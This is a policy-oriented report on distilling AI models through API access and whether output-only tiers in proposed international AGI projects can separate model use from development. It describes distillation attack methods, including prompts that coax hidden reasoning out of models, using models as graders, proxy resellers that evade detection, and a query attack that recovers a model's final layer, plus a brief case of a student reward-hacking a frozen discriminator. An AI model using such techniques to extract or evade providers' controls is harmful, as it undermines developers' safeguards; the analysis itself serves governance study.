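# Distillation through API access and the separation of model use from model development

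## What an output-only tier is and what it is meant to withhold

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models, mostly to turn a large, expensive model into a small, cheap one that performs nearly as well on the tasks they care about. The practice becomes contentious when the teacher and student have different owners, because someone who can only query a model may be able to use its answers to build a rival.

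In recent years researchers have drafted plans for joint international projects that would develop the most advanced AI on behalf of several countries. Some of these plans divide the participants into an inner group that builds and holds the models and an outer group that may only use them. An output-only tier is a class of membership or access for the outer group. It allows queries to a model but withholds the model's weights, its training data and the methods that produced it. Such a tier makes sense only if using a model can stay separate from the ability to develop one, and distillation is the most direct threat to that separation.

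### Models, training and access

Current general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the network makes fewer mistakes, and the finished weights are the model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power ("compute") can run the model, train it further or remove its safeguards. Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually meter use by the token.

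The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers make such a model. They begin with pre-training, in which the network learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months. It produces a base model with broad knowledge, which post-training then makes useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on selected examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts and the training procedure rewards the good ones, which may be answers that people preferred or answers that a program verified, such as a sum or a piece of code. Many recent models have also learned to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this text is called the chain of thought, or reasoning trace.

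Post-training needs much less compute than pre-training but a great deal of human labour, and developers have begun to save on that labour with synthetic data, meaning training examples that a program or another model generates. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, while earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data in pre-training. These trends help someone trying to copy a model, because post-training has become more important and can run partly on text written by models, which is what an outside user receives.

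In an output-only tier, the user's software sends prompts through an API (application programming interface) and receives answers from a model running on the owner's servers. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI collectively, describes this arrangement as one that exposes "behavior but not weights". In an open-weight release, by contrast, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls a developer loses over downloaded copies: monitoring usage, limiting the rate of queries, spotting anomalous activity, cutting off a user, updating the safeguards and withdrawing the model altogether.

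An output-only tier appeals to hosts because they keep all their controls over access to the model. However, those controls govern only future queries. A host cannot recall answers that a user has already saved, and a distiller needs those answers to train another model.

### What the proposed projects would hand out

Cost is one reason countries might pool their efforts, and one reason many would end up as users. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the cost of a training run for the most capable models at $10 million to $100 million. If past trends continued, he expected it to reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, which few states could pay alone.

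The plans differ in how much they release. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is among the strictest. It proposes a single, highly secure facility with a monopoly on advanced AI, while every signatory state bans training runs above a set amount of compute anywhere else. Many states would join the ban, but few would take part in the most advanced research. All signatories would share the benefits, which Hausenloy and colleagues expect to begin with scientific results such as medical breakthroughs, released after a safety check. A drug's formula carries almost no information about the model that found it, so sharing such results gives a distiller little to work with. That protection would weaken at a later stage, which the plan also allows for, when member states use general-purpose models themselves.

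Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network, gave its members free access to all inventions, technical data and information as well as satellite service. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) treats it as a precedent for governing AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which means roughly an AI that matches capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. The paper suggests sharing AGI technology more narrowly than Intelsat did, with full access for a small number of founding members and less for a wider circle. It leaves to later work how such a project could spread beneficial technology while holding back dangerous capabilities. According to the paper, access to the underlying technology was one of the main benefits the European allies got from Intelsat. An outer member of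 an AGI project would go without that access, and so would have more reason to look for another way to get it.

Forethought's later note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a full output tier. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with countries essential to the chip industry, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries could buy in as non-founding members. Those that stay out but agree to stop training frontier models would count as "in good standing". They would receive cheap, restricted API access, the ability to trade in AI-related products, and commitments that the members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would also reserve 10% of its shares for them, half divided equally among the countries and half by population. Countries that are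 neither members nor in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

Outsiders give up developing frontier models in return for access to them. The note's reasons for this bargain are fairly clear. A monopoly, even a short one, would let the project slow down at dangerous moments, and outsiders who benefit from the arrangement have less reason to race or steal. But a country that stops training frontier models in exchange for access receives a steady supply of outputs that it could use to train one.

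The note's security measures are designed to prevent theft of the weights. The project would encrypt its weights and divide them among the founding members, so that decrypting them would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought says strong information security is meant to stop non-member states from stealing the weights and building more advanced systems unsafely. But a country that distils the models through the API has no need to steal the weights. The word "restricted" may be meant to cover distillation, but the proposal doesn't specify the restriction, and the attached draft treaty instead describes the benefit as buying API access to models that the project has chosen to open. Forethought presents the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

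The equity might instead give countries some reason not to undercut the company, since they would lose money as shareholders. Most countries would have little money at stake. If 150 countries were in good standing, each would get about a thirtieth of one per cent from the half that the project divides equally, although populous countries would get considerably more from the other half.

Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and leading companies. He compares it with the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which three tiers of partner countries differ in what they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft. He says any such project would have to choose how to provide access to the model it trained. It could let users in all participating countries query the model centrally through an API, which he thinks would improve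 information security and lower the risk of theft or misuse. Or it could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would adapt the model to local purposes and run their own API. That would be faster and more efficient for users, and members may insist on it.

He compares transferring weights to shipping enriched uranium from a central plant to power stations under inspection. Inspectors would have to check that licensees had not copied the model or fine-tuned it towards dangerous capabilities. He briefly discusses countries outside the partnership, saying that there is a moral case for giving them access, that there may be deals to strike, and that somebody should study what bargaining power they have.

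In the uranium comparison, a country that only queries the central model is like one that imports electricity and never handles fuel. An API differs in that the country can use the model's answers to train another model, while imported electricity doesn't help anyone learn to enrich uranium.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) raised this problem when discussing an international AI safety research project whose staff would need access to leading companies' models. It warned that participants might copy the weights, "clone the model via access to its outputs", or learn enough about the architecture and training to reproduce it. Its evidence for cloning was Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers built in 2023 using another model's outputs. Discussing a separate body that would spread access to AI around the world, the paper added that broadly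 deployed models may be hard to protect from imitation and that companies may restrict their APIs for this reason.

The remedies Ho and colleagues suggest are restricted membership, compartments for sensitive information, and access that depends on the type of research. They argue that people who test a model's behaviour can manage with an API, while those who study its inner workings need the weights, though perhaps not those of the newest model. This is sensible, since an API does keep researchers away from the weights and architecture. But an API alone does not protect against cloning, because the outputs it provides can be used to clone the model.

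### The parts of a development capability

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, identify data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to building frontier models, and add the people with the expertise to use them. They also distinguish a development phase, in which engineers design, train and enhance a model, from a deployment phase, in which the model does work for users. An output tier tries to divide these phases between countries, giving some the use of frontier models while withholding the ability to build them.

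A strong model to start from also belongs on the list. Developers use existing models to generate training data and speed up their own research, so whoever has a good model is better placed to make the next one.

| Part of a development capability | What the output tier does | What an outer member may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Supplies answers, never chips | Chips it owns or can buy, unless other controls prevent it |
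| Data | Withholds the original training data | The answers themselves, as new training data |
| Methods | Withholds code, architecture and training procedures | Published research, and any advice on AI engineering that the model gives |
| People | Has no direct effect | Its own engineers and those it can hire |
| A strong starting model | Withholds the weights | Open-weight models from elsewhere, and any student it trains |

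Compute is the part that a project could withhold most firmly. Sastry and colleagues point out that AI chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, so suppliers can count them and refuse to sell them. Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to control because they are intangible and easy to share. The output-only tier protects these intangible parts but does not withhold chips. That takes a separate rule, such as the one in Forethought's draft treaty that lists the purchase of frontier chips among the benefits of full membership.

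Chip controls and output tiers are also linked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and it describes distillation as a cheap way for a model to gain stronger capabilities. Distillation and techniques that spread training over many sites have made many AI projects less dependent on large central computing facilities. A leak through the API would therefore make a chip shortage easier to bear.

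### The argument for separation

A defender of the output-only tier needs a reason to believe that the model's answers will not substitute for the parts the project withholds. The argument for this rests on five premises.

1. Outputs carry too little to train a comparable model. An answer may run to a few hundred tokens, while the weights condense a training run over an immense body of material. A student might therefore pick up the teacher's manner without its competence. One result that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites should make a defender cautious here: some researchers fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art models. Fine-tuning does presuppose a base model that already knows a good deal, so the result leaves open how much came from the teacher.

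2. A copied model is not an ability to develop. Distillation needs a teacher that already exists, and for that reason, as the same report observes, it cannot directly advance the state of the art. On this view the distiller always trails and stops progressing when the access stops. The report also observes that distillation can speed up the spread of advanced capabilities, even from closed models, and a follower that stays close behind may be all that a rival state wants to be.

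3. The provider can withhold the most instructive part of an output. A reasoning trace displays the steps by which a model reached its answer, which is more to learn from than the answer alone. A provider can keep the trace on its own servers and return only the result or a summary. Honest users then lose the trace as well, and with it one means of checking the model's work.

4. The provider can cap and detect collection. Every exchange passes through its servers, so it can set quotas, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. This presumes that collecting training data requires many exchanges, that it looks different from heavy ordinary use, and that the provider knows who is asking. A proxy reseller, which sells on access through accounts of its own, undermines the last of these assumptions.

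5. Rules deter those whom the provider cannot stop. They may take the form of contract terms, national law or undertakings between states. A country in good standing under Forethought's scheme would put its API access, its AI trade and its equity at risk. It will weigh that risk by its chance of being found out, and by how much it would still need the project once it had a capable model of its own.

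The argument does not require every premise to be fully true. A project could leave its API open without other safeguards if a student model learned almost nothing from outputs, but if the student learns a great deal, the project has to combine hidden reasoning, limits on collection and the threat of penalties, because each has gaps that the others must cover.

The claim that copying a model does not give a country the ability to develop one could be true even if all the other claims failed. The project would then keep its lead but lose control over use. The outer member would hold the weights of its student model, and so have the freedoms that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* associates with downloaded weights. It could remove safety mechanisms, build the model into autonomous agents and pass it on to others, all without the developer's knowledge. A project that mainly aimed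 to stay ahead could accept this, but one meant to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading would already have failed, even if the outer member never trained a frontier model.

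## How a model is trained on another model's outputs

Distillation began as a way for companies to compress their own models, and the original method uses more information than an API normally returns. Later methods need only the text of the teacher model's answers, so an outside user can use them too.

### Learning from full probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, three researchers at Google, named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They observed that people tend to equate a model's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how the knowledge could move into a network of a different shape. They suggested thinking of the knowledge as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs, which a second network can learn with entirely different weights.

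A network that chooses among options computes a score for each one, called a logit. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of option i, qᵢ is its probability, and T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, making differences among the unlikely options large enough to learn from.

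A language model makes this calculation every time it picks a token. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into the" and, for simplicity, the teacher has only three words to choose from.

| Next word | Teacher's logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 | Target if the student sees only the sampled word "cup" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 5 | 72.7% | 59.2% | 100% |
| mug | 4 | 26.8% | 35.9% | 0% |
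| carpet | 0 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 0% |

Suppose the student initially gives each word a probability of one third. If it trains on the sampled word, "cup", the update raises that word's logit and lowers those of "mug" and "carpet" by the same amount. If it trains on the teacher's probabilities at T = 1, the update lowers the logit of "carpet" five times as much as that of "mug". Unlike a single sampled word, the full distribution shows that a mug is a reasonable place for tea and a carpet is not.

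Many samples would show it too. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, from a company that sells tools for training models, explains that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. But "carpet" turns up about once in 204 samples, so a distiller with only text would need hundreds of samples at this one point in one sentence to estimate what the probabilities give at once. If an API hides probabilities, the distiller can still get the information but has to collect more data.

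Hinton and his co-authors trained the student on a weighted average of two losses:

L = w · T² · (−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ) + (1 − w) · (−log r)

The first bracket is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q, both at the raised temperature, and is smallest when the two match. In the second bracket, r is the probability that the student assigns to the correct answer at a temperature of 1, for examples whose correct answer is known. The researchers usually got their best results with much less weight on the second bracket. The first bracket's influence on the student's weights shrinks as the temperature rises, and the factor T² compensates for this. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

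"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test of distillation on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the images used to train the smaller network. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected its bias against answering "3". They chose the correction that scored best on the test itself, which somewhat inflates the figure. The smaller network had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network assigned to images of other digits.

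### Getting by with text alone

A language model makes one choice after another, so a distiller can apply the same loss at every position in a text. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016), a paper on machine translation, calls this word-level distillation. It requires the teacher's probability for every word in the vocabulary, which meant 50,000 numbers per position in the paper's English–German experiment. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which deals with training small models to operate websites, adds that the teacher and student must share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, so that their lists of options match. The strongest closed models usually provide neither the probabilities nor a shared tokenizer.

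Kim and Rush also wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities over whole sentences. The loss for a source sentence s would be

L = −Σₜ q(t | s) log p(t | s)

where q is the teacher's probability for a complete translation t, and p is the student's. The number of possible translations grows exponentially with length, so nobody can compute this sum. Kim and Rush replaced the teacher's whole distribution with its single most likely translation, which they found approximately by beam search, a procedure that extends several promising partial sentences at once and keeps the best. If ŷ is that translation, the loss shrinks to

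L = −log p(ŷ | s)

The method is to train a teacher model, use it to translate the training sentences, and train the student on those translations. The student's loss is the ordinary one for training on text, with the teacher's translation in place of a human one.

The student trained on the teacher's top translations roughly matched the much larger teacher and ran ten times faster, although each of those translations accounted on average for only 1.3% of the teacher's probability in one language pair and 2.3% in the other.

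Kim and Rush built their own teacher, but the last step of their method requires only the teacher's text. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, describes sequence-level distillation as the dominant approach when an API returns only text. The distiller collects prompts and the teacher's answers, then fine-tunes the student to predict each token of the answer given the prompt. The loss covers only the answer tokens.

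Text is a flawed training material because it mixes the teacher's decisions with its writing style. A small model learning to use websites has to learn which button to click, but *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* points out that training on a frontier model's text also requires it to learn that model's phrasing and tone, which takes up a significant part of the training effort.

### Four uses of a teacher

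OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* lists three things a student model can learn from: another model's answers, its reasoning, and its judgements about which answers are better and why. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a further use, inventing tasks for reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning on answers is the sequence-level distillation just described, and the distiller's main decision is what to ask. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), a developer can target specific skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many. Someone who wants a better programming model sends programming problems. Prompts are easy to find. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) took 200,000 from a public collection of chatbot conversations and had GPT-5-Chat, a closed OpenAI model, answer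 them. A distiller can also run the code or check the math and discard wrong answers, so the student may train on a set with fewer errors than the teacher produced.

A student model can learn more from a reasoning trace than from an answer alone. If the question is 17 × 24, the answer 408 gives the student only the result. A trace that works out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and adds them shows a procedure that also works for other numbers. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, calls such traces a prime target for distillers. Developers usually hide them, so distillers ask for substitutes. Anthropic describes prompts that asked its model, Claude, to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The resulting explanation may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, but it can still be good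 training data if the steps are right. The Frontier Model Forum also describes distillers submitting a draft chain of reasoning and asking the teacher to criticise and improve it.

Reinforcement learning requires a score for each of the student's attempts. A program can check the answer to a sum, but it can't reliably judge the quality of a legal memo. A distiller can instead send the memo to a stronger model with a rubric (a list of criteria) and use the resulting grade as the reward. Anthropic reports that prompts of this kind have made Claude function as a reward model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some distillers also ask the grader to explain its criteria, how it identifies errors and how it weighs different factors, which also yields reasoning data. Because grading every attempt takes many queries, a distiller could collect a limited set of judgements and train a separate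 reward model to imitate them.

Reinforcement learning also needs a large supply of tasks, such as programming problems with tests that show whether a solution works. Skilled people can write these tasks, but slowly. Anthropic says distillers have instead tried to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks with its models. The student attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training reinforces whatever worked, so the student never has to imitate the teacher's solutions. It could in principle learn to solve problems that the teacher can pose but not solve, which somewhat weakens the idea that a distiller must always lag behind its teacher.

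### Grading the student's own attempts

A student model trained only on a teacher's answers learns from the contexts the teacher produces. When the student generates its own text, each token becomes part of the context for the next, so an early mistake can lead to contexts that were absent from its training data. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard et al., 2023) describes this as a mismatch between training and use that can cause errors to cascade. The problem is worse in long tasks. If a student gets each step wrong 5% of the time, independently, about 64% of its 20-step solutions will contain at least one mistake, and the teacher's clean solutions have few examples of how to recover from such mistakes.

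To fix this, they have the student generate text and the teacher assess every token of it. They call this on-policy because the student trains on text from its own policy, the reinforcement learning term for a model's way of choosing what to do. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text is off-policy. The on-policy loss compares the teacher's next-token probabilities with the student's at each point in the student's text, including the points after the student made a mistake.

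Thinking Machines uses chess to explain the difference. A beginner who watches a grandmaster sees excellent moves, but in positions the beginner will rarely reach. A beginner who plays without a coach learns the result, but not which move lost the game. Token-level grading is like having each of the beginner's own moves rated on a scale from blunder to brilliant.

In one of the company's examples, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and answered wrongly, since the cubes melt and the correct number is zero. The teacher's probabilities heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. The final answer drew no penalty because it followed predictably from the earlier tokens. An answer written by the teacher would have shown correct reasoning, but not where the student's own reasoning went wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning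 would have marked the whole attempt as a failure without showing where the error began.

*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* reports that the teacher's guidance matches the ideal training signal much better on the student's incorrect attempts than on its correct ones, where the guidance tends to become noisy. A distiller with a limited number of queries would probably do best to use them on the incorrect attempts.

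Token-level grading requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, so it can't be done through an API that returns only text. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines a form of on-policy distillation that needs only the teacher's text. The student writes several attempts at a prompt and is trained on feedback derived from that text. The next round uses attempts by the updated student. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of teacher answers isn't on-policy, because the feedback doesn't depend on what the current student writes.

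The teacher can provide feedback by grading the student's answers in words, but Chi and colleagues trained a student without asking the teacher to grade anything. They first fine-tuned the student for one pass on GPT-5-Chat's answers. They also built a discriminator, a copy of the student with an extra output that gives each answer a single score, and trained it to score the teacher's answer above the student's for the same prompt. The student then wrote new answers, with the discriminator's score as the reward. Both models continued training, the student to earn higher scores and the discriminator to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's. The discriminator had to keep training because, when the researchers froze it, the student began within about 300 steps to earn high scores with excessively long answers.

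This method uses a fixed set of teacher answers, which the distiller can collect before training begins. The student can still get feedback on its own attempts if the host later closes the account. This feedback is coarser than in the method of Agarwal and colleagues, because the discriminator scores whole answers without identifying the token where one went wrong. Hiding probabilities therefore withholds some information from the outer tier, though less than it might seem.

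### What the outputs might cost

Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges in what it describes as distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies. It did not publish the number of tokens or the amount paid for them. If each exchange produced 2,000 output tokens, the total would be about 32 billion, which would cost about $640,000 at an assumed price of $20 per million.

The total depends heavily on the kind of work. Reasoning traces are long. Coding agents often resend files and earlier steps with each request, so their inputs can be many times larger than their outputs.

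| Assumptions for 16 million exchanges | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 output tokens each, at $20 per million | 32 billion | $640,000 |
| 10,000 output tokens each, at $20 per million | 160 billion | $3.2 million |
| 2,000 output tokens each at $20 per million, plus 20,000 input tokens each at $4 per million | 352 billion | $1.92 million |

The basic estimate of $640,000 leaves out input tokens, failed or useless data, training the student, staff, and any markup or discount from a proxy reseller. If the distiller has to discard half the answers, each usable one costs twice as much. A research-sized dataset costs far less. The 200,000 answers that Chi and colleagues used would cost about $6,100 at the same output price, even if every answer reached their limit of 1,536 tokens.

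A student needs pre-training before it can learn much from a teacher's answers, so the distiller must train or obtain a base model and then pay to train it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, but that figure includes pre-training, so it isn't a fair comparison with the cost of distillation alone. The further training is modest for a small student. In Thinking Machines' calculation for a student with 8 billion weights and a teacher with 32 billion, generating 400,000 worked answers took a little over twice as much computation as training the student on them. Training a frontier-sized student would take far more computation. Reuters also notes, in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that distillation still requires advanced computing power.

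Still, a state could afford any of the amounts in the table. If an output tier's prices were high enough to deter distillation, honest members could hardly afford to use it.

### What counts as distillation

American officials and companies sometimes describe distillation as theft. LawAI, a legal research institute, objects that a distiller does not break into a developer's systems to download the weights or source code, and that the model remains a black box to the distiller. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* makes a similar distinction, reporting that the operators of a campaign to extract hidden reasoning manipulated their interactions with the models without breaking encryption or compromising a database. Stealing the weights gives someone an exact copy of the model, while distillation produces a different model, possibly of another size and design, that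 resembles the teacher where the training data covered the teacher's behaviour.

Querying a model can also reveal some of its actual weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the entire last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer turns the model's internal state into logits, and they recovered it up to certain mathematical symmetries. They estimated that the same layer of GPT-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000 in queries. The attack left the rest of each network unknown. Distillation trains new weights rather than trying to recover the teacher's.

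The line between distillation and ordinary synthetic data is less clear, because "synthetic" only describes where the data came from. Random sums generated and solved by a program are synthetic data, but training on them isn't distillation because there is no teacher model. When a language model writes the examples and another model trains on them, the data is also synthetic, but the training is distillation. The Frontier Model Forum lists synthetic data generation as a distillation method and acknowledges that all the methods it lists also have benign uses. According to Semafor, OpenAI looks for users who score its models' responses, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data, and treats this behaviour as a warning sign. However, a company might have a legitimate reason to generate synthetic messages in bulk, such as building a spam filter. Distillation is unauthorised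 when the model's owner has refused permission, which can't be determined from the data alone.

Published definitions differ on whether the distiller has to do the prompting. The Frontier Model Forum defines distillation as training a second model on an original model's outputs so that it learns to replicate the original's knowledge and capabilities. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, described it more narrowly as prompting a model to generate outputs that can serve as training data for a different one. CNAS likewise describes a developer prompting one model and using the responses to train another.

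A developer who collects billions of web pages for pre-training may also collect text that people copied from a chatbot. Read literally, the Frontier Model Forum's definition of distillation could cover this, since the new model trains on the chatbot's outputs and may acquire some of its abilities. Toner's definition excludes it because the people who posted the text weren't asking for training data. Her definition is better here because the developer chose neither the teacher nor the questions, and if stray text were enough, almost any recent model trained on the open web would count as distilled. A model can therefore pick up a chatbot's phrasing, or even call itself by the chatbot's name, although its developer never queried the chatbot.

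Buying other people's chat logs to train a model is harder to classify, because the buyer sends no prompts. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls the purchase of third-party conversations an "elusive vector". Such a purchase should count as distillation, because the buyer deliberately chooses a particular model's answers as training material and the student model learns from them just as it would if the buyer had sent the prompts. A definition that depends on prompting would exclude this case, so a workable one is the deliberate use of another model's outputs to train a model, whoever sent the prompts. Whether the purchase is unauthorised is a separate question, since the buyer may never have agreed to the model owner's terms.

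Chat logs are limited as training material because the buyer can't choose the prompts or have the teacher model grade the student's answers, and the logs may come from an outdated version of the teacher. But they are still a problem for an output tier. A member state's hospitals, ministries and companies would produce millions of genuine conversations in the course of their work, and a government could collect these into a training set without sending any suspicious queries.

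Developers also distil their own models, using the same technique with the owner's consent. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) shows how common this is. Google trained its Gemma 3 models with the help of a large teacher. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for different domains and distilled them into its V4 model, and NVIDIA did much the same with more than ten specialist teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. These specialists are usually no bigger than the student. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contained a hint about the desired behaviour, and training pushed the model to behave the same way without the hint. A definition of distillation would exclude most of these cases if it required a larger teacher, and all of them if it required the teacher and student to have different owners.

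Developers who distil their own models can use full probabilities and grade every token, as DeepSeek and NVIDIA did. In a joint project, the host could do the same, but the outer members would have only text from the host's model. Once an outer member has trained a student, however, it has the student's weights and can read all of its probabilities. It could then use token-level grading to pass the student's skills to smaller models, or train several specialist students and merge them into one.

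## What a student model learns and what it fails to learn

The case for an output-only tier assumes that a model's answers carry too little information to train a comparable model. Experiments from 2023 mostly supported this assumption. In 2025 researchers began to train students on long reasoning traces as well as finished answers. Small students then came close to much larger teachers in mathematics and programming, but their knowledge of facts improved much less.

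### Imitation before reasoning traces

Alpaca, the Stanford model that Ho and colleagues cited as evidence of cloning, learned from 52,000 generated examples in 2023. Similar models soon followed, and the developers of one, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims. They fine-tuned three open models, with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights, on up to 150 million tokens. Their main dataset came from public sources and required no queries to ChatGPT. It combined about 50,000 conversations users had posted online, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on public channels.

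About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the students did badly on Natural Questions, which tests facts covered by Wikipedia.

| Training | Student with 7 billion weights | Student with 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 17 | 20 |
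| Broad set of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Broad imitation made both students worse at recalling facts, and adding more conversations didn't help. The crowd workers had missed this because the students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the student with the most training also used a list 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the base model and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. Nearly all the student's answers, including the wrong ones, had an authoritative tone.

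Gudibande and colleagues found that using a larger base model improved the student far more than adding imitation data did. They concluded that a model's capabilities come mainly from pre-training and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use them. They thought a developer with a much better base model was fairly safe from imitation, while one whose advantage lay in fine-tuning data was more vulnerable.

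This result was reassuring for anyone selling access to a model in 2023, but less so than the paper's title suggests. Targeted data from a few thousand queries closed seven points of the eleven-point gap between the larger student and ChatGPT. The base models were also weak by later standards, and the training data contained ordinary chat answers with little reasoning.

### What reasoning traces changed

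In *OpenThoughts*, a project to build public training data for reasoning, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) attribute the change to models such as Gemini, QwQ and R1, which showed users their long reasoning traces. A distiller could then collect worked solutions, including false starts and corrections.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known experiment. DeepSeek used its own model R1, which had learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, to generate most of a set of 800,000 samples. It then fine-tuned several of other companies' open models on these samples, without any reinforcement learning. To test whether a small model could reach the same level without a teacher, it also trained one of those base models, Qwen2.5-32B, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science.

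| Test | 32B model after reinforcement learning | 32B model distilled from R1 | R1, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, and on AIME it came within about seven points of a teacher roughly twenty times its size. The comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher, so it doesn't show that distillation is a cheaper way to produce reasoning skills in the first place. It does show that a developer who can train on a teacher's outputs can skip reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's early attempts, reinforcement learning didn't meaningfully improve 7B and 16B models, which tended to repeat themselves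 as their answers grew longer. A 7B student trained on R1's traces scored 55.5% on AIME, higher than the 32B model trained with reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek had full access to its teacher, including every reasoning trace. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used only API access. They sent 59,029 questions to Gemini Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model that at that time returned its reasoning along with its answers. They cut the collection to 1,000 examples by removing badly formatted examples and questions that either of two open models could already solve, then sampling across 50 subjects with a preference for long traces.

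Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, compared with 60.0% for the Gemini teacher. On GPQA Diamond it rose from 49.0% to 56.6%.

The better-known AIME figure for s1 is 56.7%, which includes budget forcing. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software adds the word "Wait" so that it continues and perhaps corrects a mistake. The s1 paper presented this as a way to improve answers with extra computation. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found a similar relation between reasoning length and accuracy in distilled and non-distilled models, mainly because cutting reasoning short lowers accuracy. The rise to 50.0% is therefore the better measure of what s1 learned from its teacher.

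### Why a thousand examples can be enough

A thousand worked solutions can't contain much mathematics that was missing from the earlier training of a model with 32 billion weights. Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that pre-training on trillions of tokens had exposed the student to large amounts of reasoning, and that fine-tuning merely activated an ability it already had. One detail of their data supports this: the student improved a great deal even though their grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct.

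In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, make 16 attempts at each of 3,000 mathematics problems and sorted the 48,000 attempts by whether the final answer was right. They then trained one set of student models only on correct attempts and another only on wrong ones. On mathematics tests, the students trained on wrong attempts reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct attempts, and 94.7% of their improvement over the base model.

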